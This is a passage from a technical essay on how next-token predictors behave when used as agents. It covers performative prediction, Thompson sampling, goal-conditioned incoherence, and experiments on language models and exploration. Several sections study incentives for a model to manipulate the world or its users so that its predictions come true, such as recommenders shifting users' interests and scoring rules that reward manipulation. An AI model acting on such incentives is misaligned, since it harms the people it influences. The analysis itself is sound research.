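It is also possible to write cross-entropy training as a form of RL. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, treat the text so far as a state s and the next token as an action a. If the recorded token is x, then

∇ log π_θ(x | s) = ∇π_θ(x | s) / π_θ(x | s) = E_{a~π_θ} [ r(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

with a reward r(s, a) of 1/π_θ(x | s) if a = x, and 0 otherwise. Training treats this reward as a constant when it computes the gradient. The right-hand side is a policy gradient for an episode that lasts one step. For example, if the model gives the recorded token a probability of 0.1, sampling it yields a reward of 10, and sampling anything else yields nothing.

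The algebra is correct, but the equivalence is only between the gradients and does not make log-loss a reward for good outcomes. The states are still prefixes from the corpus, so the sampled token has no effect on the next state. Exploration can increase the return in ∇J because Gₜ includes rewards from later steps, but an episode here has only one step. Similarly, if the machine could be pulled only once, testing B would lose 0.1 even if the score were money. Here the score only measures agreement with the record, and its average under the model's own sampling is always π_θ(x | s) · 1/π_θ(x | s) = 1, so no change in behaviour could raise it.

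*Diversity or Precision?* uses the equation to design alternative rewards. One change makes the reward for the recorded token larger or smaller than in standard cross-entropy, which makes the model's predictions more concentrated or more spread out. Another slightly penalises wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely ones, or slightly rewards wrong tokens among them. The researchers trained models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then continued three of them through mid-training and RL on mathematics problems.

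In the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, concentrating the predictions more led to better results after RL, including on pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. One might expect the reverse, because spread-out predictions produce more varied attempts. But the models with more spread-out predictions lost that variety early in RL, and their responses became much shorter. Penalising unlikely wrong tokens also helped. These results concern how varied a model's attempts are when RL begins. None of the rewards credits a token for information it brings in.

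*RLP* (2025) goes further by letting the model write out reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is how much the reasoning improves the prediction. With this method, the average score of a 12-billion-parameter model on a set of benchmarks rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. The model's sampled tokens now affect a later prediction, so trying different lines of reasoning can increase the reward. However, the text itself stays the same, so reasoning can help the model learn more from the always-A records but cannot reveal what reward B gives.

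### When outputs return as training data

A more serious objection is that real training data are not always independent of the model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how the behaviour of one language model can pass to a later one. Companies train new models on the successful answers of older ones, and model-written text also ends up in ordinary pretraining data. Over several generations of models, the fixed data D become D_θ, data that depend on the model.

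Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a framework for predictions that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and note that this is an interventional distribution, the result of do(θ). The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

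PR(θ) = E_{z~D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

Their example of a biased coin shows what minimising this quantity does. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. The score is squared error instead of log-loss. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1.

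Repeatedly retraining the model on the latest data moves θ from 0 to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, until it settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The model then predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. But the performative risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33, where the model predicts 0.83, the true probability is 0.77, and the error is only 0.1833. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

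Retraining never finds this better score, because each round treats the latest dataset as fixed. Each update uses the part of the gradient that improves predictions on that dataset and omits the part that accounts for the model's effect on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods designed to find stable points converge to the model with the highest performative risk instead of the lowest.

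When a forecast can influence the event it predicts, log-loss also no longer guarantees honest reporting. Log-loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on such rules assumes the forecast cannot affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that without this assumption, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world. In an extreme case, an event happens with exactly the probability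 somebody announces. Every announcement is then accurate, but the expected log-loss is 0.69 nats for announcing 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9, and zero for 0 or 1.

Whether a model learns to act on such an incentive depends on the training algorithm. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They built small tests to find out which training methods keep an incentive hidden. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is normally zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The model can therefore accept a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later.

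Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to sacrifice the current prediction to make later ones easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still followed a gradient that reflected only its current loss, but with large populations the models often learned to make the sacrifice. Learners that happened to make their own later predictions easier scored better later, so the selection step copied them.

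Another test used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 now but lowers it by 1 in the next round. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and agents trained with ordinary policy-gradient methods did. Population-based training often led to cooperation instead. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also led to cooperation in three of five runs, even though it too counted only the immediate reward. An agent that has been cooperating has usually cooperated in the previous round, and this raises the reward it records when it cooperates again. Q-learning therefore treated an association as an effect, much like the model of the clinic's records.

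In a simulated news service, recommenders selected by population-based training became accurate sooner and changed their users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent these changes in interests by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from its own earlier influence. The method mostly worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

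Training therefore rewards a model for influencing data when the model's outputs change later data and training credits the model for its later loss. Pretraining on a finished dataset meets neither condition. A series of language models that learn from each other's text meets the first, but gradient descent on each new dataset does not credit the earlier models. Developers could supply that credit themselves, for example by repeatedly keeping the models whose successors predict best. In *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, Krueger expects pretraining to produce consequence-blind models, but notes that a model might develop its own goals during training or imitate people in the data who care about consequences.

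### Letting a predictor choose its own data

Suppose a developer deliberately provides both conditions: the model chooses actions, and its training credits each action for its effect on later log-loss. Let d_π be the distribution of observations that a policy π produces. The expected loss splits as before:

E_{x~d_π} [ −log P_θ(x) ] = H(d_π) + KL(d_π ‖ P_θ)

The entropy now depends on the policy, so the model can lower the loss either by learning to predict its observations better or by choosing actions whose results are easier to predict.

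A predictor that minimises its log-loss on payouts will pull A on the machine with the uncertain arm, because A's payout is certain and its loss is therefore zero. The first pull of B adds a loss of 0.69 nats, which is exactly the amount of information it gives about B's type, so the objective penalises all of the information gained. More pulls do not help, since the loss on A is already zero and knowing about B cannot reduce it.

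Log-loss can favour trying something new if the familiar option is noisy. If we replace A with an arm whose random payouts add 0.3 nats of loss per pull, ten pulls of it add 3 nats, while ten pulls of B add only 0.69, all on the first pull. The predictor will now pull B and stay with it, even if B turns out to pay 0 every time, because the payouts matter only for how well it can predict them.

Psychologists and philosophers call this the dark-room problem. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss it as a puzzle for theories in which the brain works to minimise surprise. An animal could do so by finding a dark, unchanging room and staying there, but animals generally don't. One reply, in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise depends on what an organism expects. Evolution has given animals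 expectations of food and water, so a dark room would surprise them a great deal. This reply explains the behaviour by treating built-in preferences as expectations. A predictor that simply adapts to whatever it observes has no such expectations, so the room will stop surprising it after enough time.

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes the same problem in the design of an artificial agent. Under the usual rule, the agent would have picked the actions it expected to teach it least about its surroundings. The designers changed a scaling parameter in the rule to make the agent explore.

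In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for seeing predictable things. The agent fits a model p to the states it has seen in an episode and receives log p(s) for each new state s, which is minus the log-loss. Without any other reward, agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in a video game and keep a simulated robot from falling over. All these environments become chaotic unless the agent acts. In one maze, the agent even accepted unfamiliar sights for a while to reach a room that its pursuers could not enter. But Berseth and colleagues note that the agent may settle for a trivial policy in an environment that stays calm by itself. Useful behaviour under this objective therefore depends on inaction making the environment less predictable.

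A language model rewarded for predicting its own text can learn to write text that is easy to predict. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training models on reasoning problems without giving them the correct answers. Several of these methods reward the model for confidence in its own output. One uses the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, which is minus its log-loss on its own text. With every method that relied on the model's own signals, performance rose at first and later collapsed. Some models ended up writing very short or repetitive text. The paper shows that such rewards make the outputs a model already finds likely even more likely. This helps while the model's most likely answers are mostly right, but no new information comes in to correct the wrong ones.

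Rewarding high loss instead doesn't solve the problem. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a generator that writes small computer programs and a learner that predicts the bytes those programs output. The learner minimises ordinary cross-entropy. If the generator had the same objective, it could do best by writing a program that prints one byte forever. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward by inserting random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They instead rewarded the generator for learning progress, which is high when a sequence would change the learner's parameters in a similar direction to its recent learning. When programs came from a fixed distribution instead of the trained generator, the learner's predictions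 of real text, images and audio improved much more slowly with additional computing power.

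## What goes wrong when a predictor's own outputs become its actions?

A simpler way to turn a predictor into an agent is to train it only on records of someone else acting, sample from its prediction of the next action, and have a harness carry that action out. Even if the model predicts the records perfectly, it can make two errors. It can treat its own past actions as evidence about the world, and it can choose its next action as though a weaker player will choose the later ones.

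### Self-delusion over many rounds

In the prize-or-frog game, a model that imitated the expert became certain of a prize in whichever box it had just picked. That game ends after one choice, so the mistake never affects what the model does next. Ortega and colleagues also study a slot machine with five arms, where it does. One arm, θ, is the best. An expert knows which one it is but pulls it only 60% of the time:

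P(θ = k) = 1/5 for each arm k

P(a | θ) = 0.6 if a = θ, and 0.1 for each other arm

P(win | θ, a) = 0.75 if a = θ, and 0.25 otherwise

A model's data contains pulls and payouts but not θ. Suppose the expert pulls arm 3 and loses. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when another arm is, so the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best by 6. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is best, so it divides those odds by 3. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds, which is correct because the expert's choice is stronger evidence about an arm than a single payout.

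Now let the model pull arm 3 itself. If it conditions on its own pull as it did on the expert's, a loss still doubles the odds. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factor of 6 disappears and the same loss cuts the odds to a third. Before the first pull, arm 3 has a probability of 0.2 of being the best. Afterwards the probability is:

| Treatment of the model's own pulls | After one win | After one loss | After five losses in a row |
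|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Intervening, do() | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

Further play doesn't reliably correct the error. A model that is almost certain a wrong arm is best pulls it 60% of the time, as the expert would if that arm were best, and pulls the actual best arm only 10% of the time. If the model conditions on its own actions as evidence, the odds it gives the wrong arm over the best one typically grow by a factor of 1.7 per round, even though the wrong arm usually loses. If it treats its actions as interventions, those odds shrink by about a third per round.

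Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds for each treatment, and arm 1 is always the best. In one conditioning run, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although only 5 of those pulls won. In another, it tried arm 1 once and won, then went back to arm 2 for the next nine rounds. It settled on arm 1 only in the remaining run. In all three runs with interventions, the model tried at least four arms and pulled arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds, even in the run where it had not tried arm 1 before round 11.

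The six runs are only an illustration, and one of them fits the stated probabilities badly. It has 18 pulls of arm 3 in a row, which should happen about once in 10,000 attempts, because a model that follows these rules never gives any arm a probability above 0.6. The calculated odds are therefore better evidence than the runs.

### Thompson sampling

The correct rule is to sample the next action from

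P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

where the past actions a are interventions and the observations o are ordinary evidence. For the slot machine, this means updating beliefs about the best arm from the payouts alone:

P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) · Πₛ P(oₛ | θ, aₛ)

Conditioning would put an additional factor of P(aₛ | θ) into the product for every pull. The next action then comes from an average of what the expert would do for each possible θ, weighted by these beliefs:

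P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ_θ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ) · P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

An easy way to sample from such an average is to draw one value of θ from the current beliefs, then act as the expert would if that value were true. Bandit researchers call this Thompson sampling and usually present it as a sensible heuristic. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the aim of imitating an expert who has information the imitator lacks.

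The rule makes the imitator explore even though nothing rewards exploring. After one loss on arm 3, that arm has a 1/13 probability of being the best, and each other arm has a 3/13 probability. The imitator therefore has a 0.86 probability of pulling a different arm next. Its pulls are spread over several arms as long as its beliefs are, and the pulls concentrate on fewer arms as payouts come in.

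This changes the outcome for the earlier machine, where arm A always pays 0.6 and arm B always pays either 1 or 0. A predictor trained on demonstrators who knew B's type stays with A if it starts there, because it treats that choice as proof that B is bad. Under do(), pulling A reveals nothing about B, so the model pulls B with probability 1/2 each round until it knows B's type, then plays the better arm. Over ten pulls it earns 7.5 on average, compared with at most 6.85 for the plain predictor and 7.7 for testing B on the first pull.

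The model has learned to explore from records of people who never explored, but the records alone are not enough. They contain no pull of B when B is bad, so the model has to get that payout from the rules of the machine. Thompson sampling also ignores how useful the information will be. With one pull left, it still tries B half the time and earns 0.55 on average instead of 0.6. Because the model imitates the expert, it converges to the expert's policy, which on the five-armed machine means pulling the best arm 60% of the time.

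### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Training a network to follow this rule does not require writing out the causal model. Ortega and colleagues describe a scheme that needs a supply of tasks, an environment that responds to actions, and an expert who stays available throughout training. At the start of each run, the expert learns the hidden θ and the model does not. Each round has three steps:

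1. The model gives a probability to each action the expert might take, and samples its own action from those probabilities.
2. The expert names the action they would have taken at this point. The model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. The expert's answer then disappears, and only the model's own action enters the history.
3. The environment responds to the model's action, and the model receives the usual log-loss for its prediction of the response.

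Step 3 is factual teaching because the observation occurred, while Step 2 is counterfactual teaching because it scores the model against an action nobody took.

The method works because the model chooses without seeing θ, so its choices can't carry any hidden information. When the model pulls arm 3 first and loses in training, the expert's next answer is arm 3 in 14% of runs. In a log of the expert's own play, the expert pulls arm 3 again after losing on it in 27% of cases. A network trained to minimise log-loss learns whichever of these frequencies its data contain. The paper's appendix proves that a sufficiently flexible network trained with this method learns the probabilities under do(), for both actions and observations.

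Although the training data now depend on the model, its incentives do not change. No gradient passes through the sampled action, so the loss does not reward the model for an action that makes later predictions easier. Exploration appears because, when the model is uncertain what an informed expert would do, the correct prediction spreads probability over several actions.

In DAgger, an older method of imitation learning, an expert also says what to do in situations the student has reached, but the method addresses a different problem. A student that makes small mistakes ends up in situations the expert's records don't cover, where its mistakes get larger. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage over ordinary imitation shrinks as the student predicts the expert more accurately. But when the expert has information hidden from the student, even a student with perfect predictions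 and unlimited records needs the expert's answers.

Counterfactual teaching can't be applied directly to recorded demonstrations, because a log shows only what followed the expert's own actions. Suppose a log begins with the expert pulling arm 3, and the model samples arm 4. The developer can still compute the loss for the first prediction, but the log doesn't contain the reward arm 4 would have given on that machine or what the expert would have done next. Switching to another log that begins with arm 4 doesn't help. The expert in that log probably pulled arm 4 because it was the best arm on that machine, so the continuation would show arm 4 winning too often. Any solution requires assumptions about the hidden variable, and the paper leaves the problem open.

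Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token x and its intervened version do(x) as different symbols, because they justify different inferences. With three binary variables, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. This is a practical complication for chat models, which would have to learn both versions of every token because either party to a conversation could write almost any sentence.

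### When self-delusion matters

The harm depends on how much the expert knew and how quickly observations reveal the hidden fact. On the five-armed machine, a loss raises the model's confidence in the arm it pulled only if the expert picks the best arm more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. With a less skilled expert, the model would correctly lose confidence after a loss. If the best arm paid 99% of the time and the others 1%, a loss would divide the odds by 99, and the false factor of 6 from the model's own pull would hardly matter.

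Language models predict text whose writers often knew more than they wrote down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model answering questions about a research paper. The input doesn't show who wrote the paper, so the model samples the name Maxwell, and its statement that Maxwell is the author becomes part of the input. Because people who write such statements usually know who the author is, the model then gives high probability to further text that treats Maxwell as the author. If the input had included the paper's first page, which names the author, the sampled guess would have added no information.

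### Expecting a weaker player

The second error, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, can arise even when no fact about the environment is hidden. They explain it with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Choosing a heart first wins with probability 1/2, whatever the player chooses later. Any other sequence loses.

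Train a model on people who choose every card at random, and label each game as won or lost. To get good play, start the model's input with the label "won" and sample the cards it predicts. This is goal-conditioning. Random players who open with a diamond win only 1/4 of the time, because they must choose two more diamonds by chance. By Bayes' rule,

P(diamond first | won) = (1/2 · 1/4) / (1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 1/3

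The prediction is correct, since two thirds of the random players who won opened with a heart. But using it to choose the first card is worse than tossing a coin. Nobody in the data won by playing a heart after opening with a diamond, so the model never does this. It would therefore win every game it opened with a diamond, but its first choice reflects how the random players would have continued.

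*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes the error as answering the wrong question. The conditioned model finds actions that tend to lead to a win if the players in the data make the later choices, but an agent needs actions that lead to a win if it makes those choices itself. Even a model that accounted for its own later choices could still play suboptimally. If it chose its first card in proportion to its own chances of winning, it would give a diamond a weight of 1 and a heart a weight of 1/2, and so open with a diamond only 2/3 of the time.

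A model trained on games by players of mixed ability tends to avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row. If mostly weak players have tried an opening that works only with precise play afterwards, their results make it look bad. More data from the same players will not help, since the model already predicts them perfectly.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

Now let the conditioned model play many games, keep the ones it wins, and train it on those. All of its games that open with a diamond win, and half of those that open with a heart do. In the new data, the share of wins that open with a diamond is

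(1/3 · 1) / (1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2) = 1/2

Each further round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond against a heart:

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins after opening with a diamond | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 |

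Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any task with finitely many steps, states and actions, as long as the original policy gives every action some probability in every state. That condition matters for exploration because retraining multiplies the odds of an action by how well it has worked, so an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If none of the original players had ever opened with a diamond, the model would never start doing so, however many times it was retrained.

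Karwowski and Douglas add that the expected reward never falls from one round to the next. They also show that when actions have predictable effects, retraining is equivalent to applying a single, stricter condition to the original data. The model in the last row of the table plays as if somebody had selected the random card sequences that would win four times out of four. This equivalence does not hold when what happens after an action depends on chance. They also tried retraining on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems, the largest with 122 states. Over four rounds, the rise in reward and the fall in incoherence had an average correlation of 0.98.

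Retraining can correct self-delusion too, even without an expert to consult. In the prize-or-frog game, the model's own choices win a prize half the time, so a model trained on a log of those choices and their outcomes learns 1/2, the probability under do(). The outcomes must come from the real environment, because a model that wrote them would record a prize every time and then learn from that record. Ortega and colleagues give the same warning about adding a model's text to the web and training on it again.

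The log must also include the failures. If the developer kept only the games in which the model found the prize, every entry would read "prize", as in the expert's log. Fine-tuning a model only on its successful attempts can therefore reduce incoherence without removing self-delusion.

Douglas and colleagues tested the fix for each error with small transformers. The first task was a padlock with 15 switches and a secret code. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so the lock opened as soon as they set the last switch. A model trained on these records could learn ten digits at most, yet it predicted that its own guesses would open the lock. The KL divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true chance was 1.39 nats, the same as for being certain of something with a true probability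 of 1/4.

Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked, reduced the divergence to 0.18 but raised the share of locks it opened only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model no longer predicted that a guess would succeed, but it was not much better at searching for the code. A model trained only on random attempts opened 0.05% of the locks, so the expert records were valuable even though they caused the false predictions of success.

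The second task was tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. The model was a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a desired result and the state of the game and generates moves to match. It trained on all 255,168 possible games. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 1/2. When the model moved first, conditioning on a win gave an average score of 0.71, compared with 0.57 without conditioning. Retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised the score from 0.71 to 0.82, and a second round raised it to 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68.

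These gains agree with the theory, but the measured incoherence did not fall steadily. In games where the model moved first, it fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. The theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit of many rounds, so two rounds neither confirm nor refute it. The experiment also lacks a control that received the same amount of extra training on other games.

### Tests on language models

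These errors are harder to test for in a language model, because researchers don't know what the people who wrote its training text knew and left out. Most experiments instead look for a symptom, which is that the model changes its behaviour after seeing its own output, even though that output contains no new information.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, come closest to a direct test. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it revise its answer after advice from a fictitious second model. Its first answer was visible in some trials and replaced by "xx" in others. The model had produced that answer from the same question, so seeing it added no evidence about the city. Yet the model changed its mind in only 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible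 and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its mind.

Self-delusion predicts this pattern, but another result from the same experiment fits less well. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal Bayesian observer and found that the model gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. If it had mistaken its first answer for evidence, it should have been less likely to change it. Training that teaches models to be consistent, or to defer to criticism, might explain part of both findings.

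A bandit experiment comes closer to the five-armed calculation. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a history of randomly chosen pulls and repeated the last one up to 100 times, so how often an arm appeared was unrelated to how good it was. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, and mostly chose the arm with the best rewards so far. The paper attributes the copying to supervised pretraining and recommends RL on the model's own actions. Such training may not be enough to produce good exploration, since *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained on bandits permanently abandoned the best arm more often than the pretrained model did.

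*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical mistakes either in a model's own output or in text from a user. Models often corrected the user's mistake but missed their own. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could otherwise correct. Adding "But" or "However" after the mistake restored some of the corrections, so the models were capable of making them. One explanation is that published text seldom contains a mistake followed by its correction, since authors fix mistakes before publishing. A sentence's appearance in published text is then evidence that someone checked it, but nobody has checked a sentence the model has just sampled.

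A model's past actions can also be misleading evidence about who is acting. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns, adding a number from a supplied list each time. They then rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. They scored each new addition separately, so an old error did not automatically make a later answer count as wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with a clean history but still got worse with a faulty one.

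In a record of human work, earlier errors are a good reason to expect more, because they suggest a careless worker. In this experiment the researchers had planted the errors, so they were not evidence about the model. Half of the mechanism behind incoherence is that the model treats a sequence of actions as evidence about the policy that will produce the next one. Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering showed no such decline, even with a history full of wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have directed these models towards success instead of likely continuations. But the software also removed earlier reasoning from the input, and the models worked out each new turn without referring back to their old answers, so RL may not be the only reason.

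Models that reason can still be misled by a wrong draft. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed solutions into the input of 11 reasoning models and asked them to check the draft before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, but that of GPT-5 only from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, solutions written after a failed draft were also closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch.

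The drafts in this experiment came from other models, which makes all these results harder to interpret. If a model imitates any text in its input, its failure to discount its own actions is only part of the problem. The do() rule would remove the false evidence from the model's own choices, but it would not stop the model from copying a mistake in text it didn't write, even after identifying the mistake.

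Deleting the model's earlier outputs is a crude alternative to treating them as interventions. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents pay more attention to their own previous responses as an interaction gets longer, and tend to repeat them. Regularly cutting the history back to the latest turn, instead of keeping all of it, raised the average score over eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-8B's score in a maze rose from 39 to 83.

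Cutting the history also removes the agent's observations, such as which corridors were dead ends. This could only hurt an agent that used its history correctly. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with its full history on the web-shopping and household tasks. The do() rule would keep the observations and only stop the agent from wrongly treating its own actions as evidence.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest of them showed the smallest effects in the one comparison that included them. None of the experiments tests whether a language model avoids good plans because it expects poor play from itself later. Karwowski and Douglas propose training a sequence model on a game such as chess, with full control over who plays in the data. Researchers could then calculate the best first move for those players and the best first move for the model itself, and see which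 one the model chooses.

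## Can a model trained only on passive data learn how to explore?

Self-delusion arises because the people in the records knew something that the model can't see. Suppose instead that they start out ignorant, run experiments and act on the results. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can learn to experiment by imitating such people, and can use the results of its own experiments in situations that the records never contained. The model takes no actions during training, but it must be able to act afterwards.

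### Experts who experiment first

Lampinen and colleagues consider a system of n variables connected by a causal graph. An expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others:

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ)

The expert then uses the results to choose the best intervention for a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible.

The experiments are easy to imitate because the expert goes through the same list of variables every time. A model that repeats them on a new system gets the same kind of evidence the expert had. Choosing an action from that evidence is then an ordinary prediction problem.

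The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out learning to explore from passive data, because the model only needs to learn a procedure that works on many systems. It can get the facts about each system from its own interventions, so it doesn't need to know in advance what an intervention will do.

The argument assumes that the experiments are enough to identify the causal structure, and that the records include their results. The formal version also assumes finitely many variables, linear effects and no causal loops, although Lampinen and colleagues say many of these details are easy to change. In practice, the model must also be able to experiment on new systems and use the results, which the argument can't guarantee.

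The expert also must not use private knowledge of the graph to choose its experiments. Otherwise, when the model makes the same choices, it could wrongly treat them as evidence about the graph.

### Graphs with a missing link

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument with five variables, A to E. Each episode used a new graph with new effect sizes and noise. The expert had five steps for experiments, enough to set each variable once to either −4 or 4. The expert was then told which variable to maximise and chose an intervention. A transformer-based network learned to predict the expert's actions from records of these episodes.

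In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. This left 1,277 possible graph structures. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E, and the network had to maximise E. In the harder version, the best choice was to set D itself.

The network got close to the best possible reward. To check whether it was following a simpler rule, Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of four such rules. One repeated whichever experiment had given the highest value of the goal variable. Another picked the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, and reversed its sign if the change was downwards. The other two relied on correlations, one controlling for the remaining variables and the other not. The network's choices matched the optimal choices more often than they matched those of any simpler rule.

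Two variations of the experiment show that the result depends on its assumptions. In one, the network could only watch the system during the first phase, in both training and testing. It did much worse, though still better than with no first phase. In the other, Lampinen and colleagues reduced the variety of training graphs. With 428 structures the network still generalised somewhat, but with 195 it overfitted and did poorly on the new graphs. Imitation can therefore teach a general procedure, but with too few examples the network may learn something that works only on graphs like those it has seen.

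Setting every variable once is not practical when there are many of them. A further experiment used ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which five. The expert experimented only on those. The network still learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone when tested on sets of five that the researchers had held out of training. It was selecting experiments for a new situation instead of repeating a fixed list, but the cue had already identified the relevant variables.

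### Finding out which feature matters

The next tests used a simulated room, which the agent received as an image, with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features was secretly the correct one, and the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that feature. It could experiment in the first three trials, using a magic wand to change a feature of an object before picking one up. In the last trial it had no wand and had to choose between objects that were each unique in a different feature.

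The network learned the strategy from an expert's records and applied it to new combinations of features. It also handled a harder setup in which, for all three features, it had to change one object and then pick up a different one. During training, the network had to predict written explanations as well, such as that shape was the correct feature and that this object was the only square one. Networks trained without these explanations learned and generalised much less well.

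Explanations also helped when the actions and rewards in the training data didn't show which rule was correct. The rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so any of the three features could have determined the reward. In later tests, a different object was unique in each feature. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped object, and those that had learned to predict explanations about colour or texture chose the object unique in that feature.

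Lampinen and colleagues then turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. They gave it four example episodes in which only two of the three features were ever correct, then tested it on an episode in which the third was correct. Chinchilla generalised to the third feature only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. With these, it still scored well above chance when the final choice included an extra object.

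The Chinchilla result is evidence that a passively trained model can extend a strategy it has just seen demonstrated. It doesn't show that the model would have experimented without the examples. The researchers also chose each set of examples from ten candidates, using performance on the two familiar features, and tested only three sets per condition.

Lampinen and colleagues say their results don't imply that passive learning is as beneficial as active learning, or that confounding is no longer a problem. They expect actively trained models to develop more robust causal strategies in general. They also note that their graphs were small and their agents had few possible experiments to choose from.

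### Imitating a learner

An expert who tests everything in order is a simple case of exploration. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, took their records from RL agents instead. They trained a separate agent on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history, from its first clumsy attempts to its final policy. A transformer then learned to predict the agents' actions:

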